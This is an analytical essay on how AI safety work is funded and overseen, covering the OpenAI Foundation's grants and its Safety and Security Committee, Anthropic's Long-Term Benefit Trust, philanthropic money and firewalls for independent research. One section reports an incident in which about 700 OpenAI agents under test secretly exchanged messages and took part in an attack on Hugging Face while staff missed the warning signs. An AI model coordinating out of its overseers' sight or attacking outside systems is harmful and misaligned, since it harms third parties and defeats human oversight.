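- Bio-resilience covers engineered pandemics, through measures such as earlier detection of outbreaks, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air.
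- Cyber-resilience is meant mainly for important institutions that cannot afford to defend their own systems against AI-assisted attacks.
- Model safety includes independent evaluation of AI systems, public infrastructure for verifying that companies deploy them safely, and research on alignment.
- Work on young people starts with independent studies of how AI affects their learning, development and relationships.

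Only model safety counts as safety research and oversight as defined here. In the June grants, it received an unknown share of $130 million. An equal split would give it about $33 million, or 5 percent of the $665 million, but nothing in the announcement implies that the split was equal.

To explain why the money is spread out, Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, but that the Foundation now regards alignment as only one part of the problem. He compares AI with fire and electricity, which became safe through building codes, fire departments, circuit breakers and independent testing laboratories. "There is no way to align fire," he told Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. On this view, even a perfectly safe model would take people's jobs.

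The comparison with fire safety supports some of the programme well. Underwriters Laboratories, one of Zaremba's examples, tested electrical products independently of their makers, and AI has few testing bodies of that kind. The comparison fits alignment less well because AI models, unlike fires, might deceive people or pursue goals their designers never intended, as Zaremba himself warns. Better protective equipment would help against a pathogen that someone designed with AI, but it would do much less against a system that its own developer could not control. The case for a broad programme is therefore sound, but it does not show that alignment needs only a small part of the money.

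Zaremba also notes that AI companies already invest heavily in model safety. That is a fair reason for the Foundation not to duplicate their work, but it isn't a reason to avoid funding outside audits of their products.

The company also makes some safety grants of its own, which do not count toward the Foundation's total. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund that the British government's AI Security Institute created, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

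### Who runs the programmes

Most of the people the Foundation named to senior posts in March 2026 had worked for OpenAI. Zaremba co-founded the company and spent more than a decade there, leading its early robotics work and starting the team behind what became its reasoning models, according to Heath. Anna Makanju, who leads work with civil society and philanthropy, was the company's vice president of global impact. Jeff Arnold, the director of operations, was an early member of OpenAI. Taylor chairs the boards of both the company and the Foundation.

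The other two came from outside OpenAI. Jacob Trefethen, the head of life sciences, had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Robert Kaiden, the chief financial officer, had worked at Deloitte and Twitter. Unlike Trefethen, an experienced grantmaker, the programme head responsible for model safety was a researcher from OpenAI, the company whose models most need checking.

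Zaremba has built advanced models, so he can probably judge a technical proposal better than most grantmakers. He would also be deciding on grants to people who might criticise his former colleagues and his own earlier work. That gives outsiders a reason to want to see which proposals he turns down as well as which he funds, though his history is not evidence that he has favoured OpenAI.

The resilience team depends on OpenAI for access to AI models as well as money. The OpenAI Foundation is seeking at least two people to help supply grantees with AI, according to its job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Resources*. They will work under Lennart Heim, the director of AI resources, and one of them will manage the relationship with OpenAI and secure access to its models. The advertisement also mentions deals with other suppliers, which would make grantees less dependent on one company.

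### A new funder or a small outlay?

The Foundation's defenders can fairly say that it is new to giving on this scale. It received its shares in October 2025, announced the heads of its main programmes the following March and was approving grants at a rate of more than $1 billion a year by December. Safety research is also a small field, and a funder that tried to spend $10 billion on it at once would probably waste much of the money. On this reading, the steep rise in spending since 2025 is a much better guide than that year's low total.

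Critics can point out that the Foundation's holding gained about $135 billion in value between the end of 2025 and November 2026, by the rough calculation above, which is 135 times what the Foundation approved in grants. A small staff doesn't always prevent quick grantmaking, either. The Foundation opened applications for its second community fund on 15 June and named 163 recipients on 1 October, so it can choose many grantees within four months when the terms are simple. In late October, a year after the $25 billion promise, it had still not published detailed plans for its fortune, according to La Nación.

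The Foundation's defenders have the better case on total spending for now. Most of the critics' figure is a paper gain that the Foundation could not easily turn into cash, and moving from $41 million to $1 billion in a year is fast for any charity. Inexperience is a weaker defense on safety, because a new funder that may need time to spend more can still decide what share of its money model safety should get and publish that share.

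Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people tend to focus on the financial side, but that it is equally important to ask whether OpenAI's products serve humanity as its founders intended. The Foundation controls the company, so it could affect AI safety more through what it lets OpenAI release than through any grant it has made so far.

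## Can a foundation that owns part of an AI company also oversee it?

The OpenAI Foundation can still stop OpenAI from releasing a model, largely because two attorneys general insisted on it. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a nonprofit that would run charitable programmes and have no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to oppose the recapitalization, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The coalition, which had campaigned against the restructuring, judged the result much better than the first proposal but weaker than the old arrangement, in which the nonprofit managed the whole business.

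### The Foundation's powers

The Foundation holds a special class of shares, called Class N. Under the memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, as long as the Foundation keeps these shares, only it can appoint directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that runs the business. It can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change the company's mission, sell major assets or create most other kinds of shares that vote on directors.

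None of these powers depends on the size of the Foundation's ordinary stake, which is roughly 22 percent. On these terms, the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares to pay for grants and still choose the whole board. But the stake helps protect the directors the Foundation has chosen. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 22 percent against a removal, the removal would need about 85 percent of the remaining votes. If the Foundation held only 10 percent, about 74 percent would be enough. In either case, the Foundation would appoint the replacements.

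When OpenAI's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The coalition considers this the most important concession, but regrets that it does not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the most direct power. It is a committee of the Foundation's board, and a contract between the Foundation and the company must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security work. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when a model is within the company's own risk limits. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get, plus any additional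 safety information they receive.

Delaware obtained nearly the same terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both states also required that, within a year, a second director serve only the Foundation. California's memorandum requires the company to report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

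### How an objection would stop a release

Only parts of the procedure are public, but an objection would probably travel as follows.

1. OpenAI's staff test the model for dangerous abilities. The company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, the Preparedness Framework, has an internal Safety Advisory Group judge which risk thresholds the model has crossed and whether the safeguards are good enough, as Not For Private Gain (2026) describes.
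2. The SSC reviews the model before its release. Its members can ask for more information, and the release may have to wait until they get it.
3. If they are still not satisfied, they can ask for a delay, require stronger safeguards or refuse their approval.
4. If management released the model anyway, the company would break its contract with the Foundation. The Foundation could sue or replace the company's directors, and the attorneys general could intervene.

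This route is weakest at its first and last steps. At the first, the committee depends on what the company's staff notice and pass on. At the last, only the Foundation's full board can replace the company's directors, and nine of the board's 11 members are company directors who would be voting on their own removal. If the board decides by simple majority, the two members who serve only the Foundation would need votes from four of the other nine.

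The Foundation's board could also change the committee. The memorandum preserves the committee's power to halt releases. Its only condition specific to other material changes in the committee's authority is advance notice to California's attorney general.

It is also unclear what counts as a safety matter. OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether the SSC had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The Preparedness Framework does not settle the question, because OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, before the recapitalization, and it does not reflect the committee's power to require safeguards.

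### Why ownership creates a conflict

If the SSC delayed a model and the delay lowered OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the Foundation's stake would lose about $2.75 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That is nearly three times the $1 billion in grants that the Foundation had approved by December 2026. The same board is responsible for both the stake and oversight of the company's safety.

The Foundation's rights to further shares make this worse, because they yield nothing if growth falls short of the tenfold target. The coalition worried in 2025 that this target could bias the SSC toward speed when caution would serve the public better.

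Commercial pressure is also growing as OpenAI prepares to list its shares in 2027. Its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a December 2026 memo that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). Halting a release would cost the company most during a period like this.

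Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer. Altman has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page critical of the company, estimates that his stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion in total.

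Some of these ties probably matter more than others. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which buy OpenAI's products. A customer benefits from a good model but also suffers from an unsafe one, so it has less reason to rush a release than someone whose fortune depends on OpenAI's growth.

Still, the memorandum lets the company's own board decide whether such ties compromise a director's independence. It also requires every member of the company's audit committee to be independent. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* reports that Vince was to chair that committee, so the board evidently considers the head of a corporate customer independent.

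The interests of the Foundation and the company can also diverge on purely financial questions. OpenAI has reportedly proposed that AI companies each give the American government a 5 percent stake. The coalition points out that OpenAI has not said whether it would issue new shares or transfer existing ones, possibly the Foundation's. At the November valuation, new shares would cost the Foundation about $14 billion through dilution, while a transfer of its own shares would cost it about $62 billion and other investors nothing. Nine directors would have to choose between these options while owing duties to both organisations. The safety duty would not help them decide, because this is not a safety matter.

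### Does the safety duty remove the conflict?

OpenAI's defenders can reply that the safety duty already deals with the problem. The Foundation is a shareholder, so directors deciding on a release must ignore its financial interests along with other shareholders'. That is much stricter than the ordinary rule for a public benefit corporation. The directors also don't personally profit when the Foundation's shares rise.

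But money can still influence a decision made for the sake of the mission. A director could sincerely believe that a richer Foundation will cure more diseases, or that the world is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. Both are beliefs about what benefits humanity, and both favour releasing the model. OpenAI explains in *Our structure* that it shares directors between the boards so that the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success "advance together". People who expect this may be slow to notice when it does not happen.

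The duty is also hard to enforce because it restricts the reasons for a decision, which outsiders rarely see. The coalition asked the attorneys general to make the SSC write down its reasons when it makes each important decision, which would at least leave a record to check. The memorandum instead requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give this training.

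OpenAI also argues that sharing directors avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because a separate board of outsiders would know less about the company's models and plans, and management could mislead it more easily. However, Kolter's position shows that a Foundation director can have access to the company's meetings and documents without joining its board. OpenAI could give the others the same access.

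In 2023, when the nonprofit still controlled the whole business, its board dismissed Altman, but he soon returned and Taylor became chair in the aftermath, according to Observer. This suggests that legal control can be hard to use in practice. Removing a chief executive is an extreme step, and a decision to delay one model would be much easier to sustain. The SSC's narrow power may therefore be more usable than the Foundation's broad one.

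### What the SSC has done

In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's questions before a final review had delayed releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that the committee has real power. Kolter gave it in court, and a committee that approved everything it received would not have caused delays. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Some of the delays may predate the recapitalization, since the committee already existed. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that mattered little to the company.

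Taylor was less encouraging at the same trial, calling the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so the coalition may read too much into his words. But an overseer also needs staff, and by September the coalition had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it supervise the company. The people the Foundation had named in March worked on grants and general operations, and it still had no chief executive.

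The SSC's members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. The company must lend the Foundation staff if it reasonably needs them, but they would be checking their own employer's work. The Foundation can easily afford its own staff. Fifty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $50 million, or 5 percent of the $1 billion in grants.

The strongest sign of improvement came on 9 September 2026, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He became the second Foundation-only director about seven weeks before the deadline, and days after the coalition had complained that the Foundation lacked a second.

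Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the American government's AI testing centre. He will now stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there, so the government loses some of the expertise he brings to the Foundation.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, but warned that these estimates were subjective. He also wrote that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The foundation probably would not have chosen him if it had wanted a docile committee.

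He has one vote, however, and his appointment did not reduce the number of shared directors. OpenAI had said that an existing director would move to serving only the Foundation. Instead it added two shared directors in July, raising the number of people on both boards from seven to nine, and then added Christiano. Every member of the SSC apart from Kolter and Christiano must be one of the nine.

### The Hugging Face incident

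In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. A team at OpenAI had already noticed in May that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages. In late June staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it.

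The incident exposed a gap in an oversight system that centres on releases. The models were still in training and testing, so no release was waiting for the committee's approval. The SSC's authority also covers model development, so it could presumably have demanded that the tests stop, but only if it had known about them. Kolter is entitled to the information the company's directors receive, but this is little help if staff do not tell the directors either.

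No public information shows whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission, and argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. The known facts support the claim about the attack better than the claim about the duty. Staff misjudged a danger and failed to run their monitoring tools on these tests, but they may have been careless, rushed or trying to save money. The duty applies to directors, and no public evidence shows that they weighed profit against safety, or that they considered the matter at all before the attack.

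OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation of the incident. By 11 September Kolter had made no public comment on this or other recent safety incidents, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site relaying a TechCrunch report. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that California's attorney general has opened his own investigation.

The committee's role in what followed is also unclear. In August OpenAI paused some training and testing of Astra, a new model, because it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra in early September. InternetUA reports that the SSC has the final say on releases such as Astra, so the committee presumably approved this one, less than two months after the attack. But it may have demanded the August pauses and those later in the autumn, agreed to them, or only learned of them from management.

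The company's first annual report would be the natural place to explain this. It was due in late October 2026, a year after the recapitalization. OpenAI had not published it by early September, and it is unclear whether the company met the deadline. The coalition had asked for the report to cover when the SSC used its powers, what staff and money the committee had, and how it learned of safety incidents. But OpenAI writes the report itself, and the memorandum requires only that the report demonstrate progress toward the mission, so it could comply without mentioning the SSC.

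### Anthropic's trust without an endowment

Anthropic separates oversight of the company from a financial stake in it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the company's directors through a single Class T share, which has no economic rights, so the trust gains nothing if Anthropic's value rises. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and to bring expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO: Who owns the company and who really calls the shots?*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust.

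| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it appoints | All | A majority |
| Economic stake in the company | About 22 percent | None |
| Power over a single release | The SSC can halt it | Only through the directors it elects |
| What directors must weigh on safety | The mission alone | The mission, shareholders' finances and the people affected |
| Main check on its power | Shareholders can remove up to a third of directors in 12 months | The founders, together with employees, can overrule it |

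The trust avoids the Foundation's conflict of interest but has less direct control. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly or veto a model. To stop a dangerous release, it would have to persuade or replace the directors it had elected, and the model could be released before it succeeded. It also lacks the money to pay for grants or independent tests.

The founders can also limit the trust's power. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. They hold these votes through a company in which each continuing founder has one vote. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the trust to run Anthropic only after enough founders have left.

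This brings back much of the conflict the trust was designed to avoid, because the founders become richer as the company's value rises. Their charitable pledge weakens the motive for personal gain, but like the Foundation's directors, they still have more to give away if the company grows.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The makeup of Anthropic's board partly supports him. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's industry has a lot of expertise in testing dangerous products, but neither man is an AI researcher. The SSC has at least two AI researchers, Kolter and Christiano.

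Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 left this arrangement in place. Only one of the company's five classes of common stock was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The public's Class A shares carry less than half of the votes on general matters. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make a hostile takeover harder.

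Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, the company counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The independent trust has therefore made it easier for management to influence the choice of directors, at least for the seats the trust does not fill.

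OpenAI has not yet explained how its own structure would work if it went public. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would remain in force after a listing. A prospectus would probably have to describe both, and might give the public its first detailed account of what the SSC can veto.

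## Can money from AI companies and their owners pay for independent safety research?

Anthropic's oversight trust has no money for research, but the company's owners have promised to give away a great deal. Researchers are independent of a developer if they can publish a finding it dislikes without losing their salary or access to its models the next year. AI money reaches such researchers mainly when owners and employees give away their shares, often through a grantmaker, or when companies pay into a shared fund that someone else manages.

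### Anthropic's founders and employees

Anthropic counts roughly 20 percent of its shares as committed to the public good, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. About 8 percentage points come from the founders' pledge of 80 percent of their holdings, and another 5 are for a new company fund. The remaining 7 or so presumably come from shares that employees donate and the company matches.

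About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its matching programme, in which the company adds non-voting shares to the vested shares that employees give to charity. It matches gifts one for one for staff whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026). Anthropic handed over about 28 million shares in October to match the gifts that employees made in August 2026. The $2 billion charge in its third-quarter accounts was for these shares, which were worth about $2.3 billion at the offer price.

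The new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is the least likely of these sources to support outside safety work. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company does its safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund is for other things, such as large donations to nonprofits or payments to workers who lose out to AI. If shareholders approve, it will start with 5 percent of the company, worth about $75 billion at the offer price. The board may add 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a set baseline.

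Anthropic wholly owns this fund, which is a limited liability company, not a charitable foundation. A foundation would have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year and file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University said in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that with this structure, "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities, but the fund would still be a poor source of pay for anyone whose job is to find fault with Anthropic.

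The founders' pledge is more promising, even though it reserves nothing for safety. Many founders and employees have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and has long prioritized AI risk. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that three of Anthropic's best-known figures, including two founders, have publicly promised at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities.

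Those ties do not guarantee much money for safety research, because the movement also supports global health and animal welfare. The Spear's article *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* reports that more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have signed a 10 percent pledge, but the company has 5,300 employees. The same article quotes Ben Morton Wright, founder of a philanthropy consultancy, as saying before the listing that he was "not seeing hard evidence of billions being committed". Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, so better evidence may take a while.

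### Money that waits in donor-advised funds

A donated share may still take years to reach a researcher. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that invests the gift until the donor recommends where to send it. The donor gets the full tax deduction at the start and can put off recommending a recipient indefinitely. Fortune (2026) reports that these accounts hold more than $300 billion in the United States and pay out about a quarter of it a year. At that rate, ignoring investment growth, about 42 percent of a gift would still be in the account after three years.

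Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, called these funds "a scandal" in *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 debate in Asterisk. The law sets no minimum payout, and the organisation that holds the account earns fees for as long as the money stays there. Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, was less worried. He put average payouts at around 20 percent a year, well above the 5 percent typical of private foundations. Reich accepted figures of 15 to 20 percent but said the industry does not publish them account by account, so some donors may be emptying their accounts while others give nothing from theirs in their lifetimes.

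Reich has the better argument for safety research. Berger's average is reassuring about charity in general, but research on how to control a new generation of models loses much of its value if the money arrives after developers have released them. Matching doesn't solve this problem, because it rewards an employee for making the gift, however long the money takes to reach a charity that does the work.

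### The estimate of $40 billion a year

Berger's best-known estimate is that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American giving. He gave it in an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), but it restates a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. In May 2026 she estimated that the planned listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets, and that donors would spend 10 percent of this a year. Berger rounds the assets to perhaps $400 billion, which gives $40 billion a year. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, though less than 10 percent of all American giving.

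Both inputs are guesses. If donors spent 5 percent, the total would be $20 billion. Reich says that even during earlier waves of new wealth, the rich gave away only about 1 to 1.5 percent a year. His figure is a share of all wealth, while the estimate uses a share of money already set aside for charity, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but at his rates $400 billion would yield only $4 billion to $6 billion. He also says the estimate could be too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have good reason to spend quickly, before the dangers peak and while charity is still needed.

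The estimate also depends on two stock market listings, and only Anthropic's has happened. OpenAI's is expected in 2027 at the earliest, according to The Paypers. Berger attributes roughly half of the assets to the OpenAI Foundation, whose grants so far are under 1 percent of its wealth. The other half belongs mostly to individuals at Anthropic, who are only now becoming able to sell their shares. The $40 billion is therefore a rough guess about later years, and Berger warns that the range of outcomes is much wider than readers might assume from a single number.

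Safety research would need only a very small share of this money. Two percent of $40 billion a year is $800 million, enough for 22 grants the size of Redwood Research's. At the low end of Reich's range, 2 percent would still be $80 million, enough for two such grants.

### Who paid for the investigation of OpenAI

Redwood is an example of the kind of group such money can support. It was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the Hugging Face attack. Coefficient had helped Redwood get started and made the $36 million grant in November 2025. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He added that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that people who learn the work at nonprofits may later join a regulator.

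Coefficient's money comes mainly from one couple, its co-founder Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). In an account published by Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, Tuna says that over $200 million of that year's money came from other donors, so the couple supplied roughly four-fifths. Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, but he also invested early in Anthropic. KSL reports that the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally.

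Coefficient also has close personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is an "Anthropic Foundation", and Coefficient also has interests in common with the OpenAI Foundation and exchanges notes with it. But a harsh critic could say that OpenAI's investigators were funded by friends of its main rival.

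There is no sign that this affected Redwood's findings, and OpenAI itself chose Redwood. An incident at Anthropic would be a harder case, because a damning report by Redwood could lower the value of shares that Coefficient's supporters plan to give away and might offend people whom Coefficient hopes to advise. This could matter even if Coefficient did not interfere, because a grantee can work out who might be upset.

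Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations. This describes future funding better than past funding. Coefficient made the Redwood grant a year before Anthropic's listing, probably mostly with Moskovitz's Facebook money. If Anthropic's donors replace Moskovitz as the main source, a fall in Anthropic's share price could shrink the budgets of many research groups at once, perhaps just after a safety failure that caused the fall.

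Redwood also depended on OpenAI, which decided whether to invite outsiders and controlled the records they needed. Donors can pay to keep a group of experts ready, but they can't make a developer give those experts access.

### Two shared funds

In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by rival companies Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million to pay for outside research. The money came from the four companies, the technology investors Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, and the Packard and McGovern charitable foundations, according to Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023). The fund's main purpose was to develop better tests for dangerous abilities in AI models.

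The Forum had the Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, run the fund to keep the donors at a distance. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund had made two rounds of grants, and the second drew more than 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The donors do not seem to have pushed Meridian out, but nobody had arranged for another outsider to take over, so control passed to the donors' own association.

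The fund also stayed small. The Forum put the fund's size at more than $10 million at the launch and again when it announced the second round. Redwood's single grant was more than three times that amount.

Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, set up its Alignment Project before OpenAI joined, and it oversees the grants through its own selection process. Business Today reports that OpenAI's $7.5 million brought the total to more than £27 million, so the company supplied about a fifth of the money. Projects usually receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing resources and expert advice. The projects range from cryptography to economics and cognitive science.

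OpenAI says its money does not "influence the existing process". The claim is credible because a government department is responsible for choosing the projects and most of the money came from others. However, grants of this size suit individual projects better than permanent institutions. A £1 million grant can pay a few researchers for a year or two but could not keep a group like Redwood ready for the next incident.

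### What sponsors do to research

Medicine has the best evidence on whether paying for research changes what it finds. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers that had compared drug and device studies with and without company funding. Company-funded studies reported favourable results about 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions about 1.34 times as often. If 60 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results and conclusions, about 76 of every 100 company-funded studies would have favourable results and about 80 would have favourable conclusions.

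The company-funded studies were no worse by the usual measures of quality, and they did better on blinding, which means not letting patients and doctors know who gets which treatment. A sponsor can influence a study in ways these measures miss, such as by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. The review also found that conclusions matched results less often in company-funded studies. But the comparison is observational. Companies may pay for trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work, so influence probably does not explain the whole gap.

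The gap can be far larger when a sponsor's main product is at stake and the work calls for judgment. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles. Of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties, 94 percent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 percent of the other 75. This too is a correlation, and the industry may have sought out scientists who already agreed with it. A fund whose sponsors pick the researchers would have the same problem.

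These numbers don't apply directly to AI. A drug trial's sponsor gains from a favourable outcome, but an AI company may also gain from an alarming finding that makes its model look powerful or encourages rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Outsiders can also repeat some tests on a released model cheaply, unlike a trial of thousands of patients. On the other hand, safety researchers often agree less than doctors do about what to measure, and many hope to work for a developer one day, both of which give a sponsor more room to shape the work. The medical evidence is therefore a reason to expect bias in AI safety research, but it gives little indication of how large that bias is.

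### A precedent from air pollution

The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit that studies air pollution, has faced the problem of doing independent research with industry money since 1980. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and carmakers have usually each provided about half of its core budget. The carmakers had their own reason to pay, because the Clean Air Act required them to show that new emission controls did not create an unreasonable risk to health.

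The Institute uses two committees of outside scientists to separate funding from research. One develops the research programme, chooses the studies and supervises them. The other takes no part in that work and reviews each study when it ends. Sponsors can suggest priorities but do not choose studies or approve reports. The Institute publishes the results and the second committee's commentary, whether or not the results suit its sponsors.

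The Institute faced its hardest test in the late 1990s. Harvard researchers had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities and found death rates 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. The EPA relied on this work to set strict new limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, which Harvard had kept private to protect the participants. Harvard asked the Institute to reanalyze the study, and the Institute chose a new team under the statistician Daniel Krewski and arranged access to the data. In 2000 the team reported a difference of 28 percent, almost the same as the original finding.

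That result was unwelcome to many industrial companies and made it easier to defend regulating the Institute's own sponsors. This is only one case, and the EPA wanted the original finding to survive. But the design works partly because the two sponsors want opposite things, so neither can easily pressure the Institute without the other noticing. Four AI developers in one fund lack this balance, since none of them benefits from stricter scrutiny of the whole industry. A government can provide that balance, as in the Alignment Project, although governments also want AI companies to invest and grow.

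### Six places for a firewall

A firewall is a rule that keeps funders from choosing projects or influencing findings. Funders can gain influence at six points, so a rule that covers only project selection leaves the other five unprotected.

1. **Writing the call.** Whoever writes it decides which questions researchers can ask. The AI Safety Fund asked mainly for new tests of models, which developers can also use themselves. A study of whether developers keep their safety promises would have fitted poorly.
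2. **Choosing reviewers.** Meridian's advisory committee included experts from AI companies as well as independent experts and grantmakers, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Company experts can spot a technical mistake, but they could do so by answering questions, without a vote.
3. **Seeing drafts.** A developer has a fair reason to check a paper for security flaws that criminals could exploit. A good contract would allow a short, fixed period for this and record every change the company requested.
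4. **Controlling publication.** Researchers need the right to publish without the company's consent. The Health Effects Institute goes further by publishing disappointing results itself, so that they do not depend on a researcher's enthusiasm.
5. **Granting model access.** The air pollution precedent helps least here. Scientists can measure exhaust without asking a carmaker, but only the developer can open an unreleased model to outsiders. It would have to promise access before it knew who would use it or what they would find.
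6. **Deciding on renewal.** A researcher who expects to need more money next year may soften this year's paper. Donors can reduce this pressure by committing money for several years to a fund, not to a project, and letting someone else decide which grants continue.

OpenAI's assurance about the Alignment Project concerns how the Institute selects projects. It covers that part of the list well, but not whether grantees will get access to OpenAI's newest models or whether OpenAI will give again. The AI Safety Fund was less insulated from the member companies from the start, because Meridian planned to draw on their expertise. The fund also lost its outside administrator within two years.

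### Would refusing the money leave too little research?

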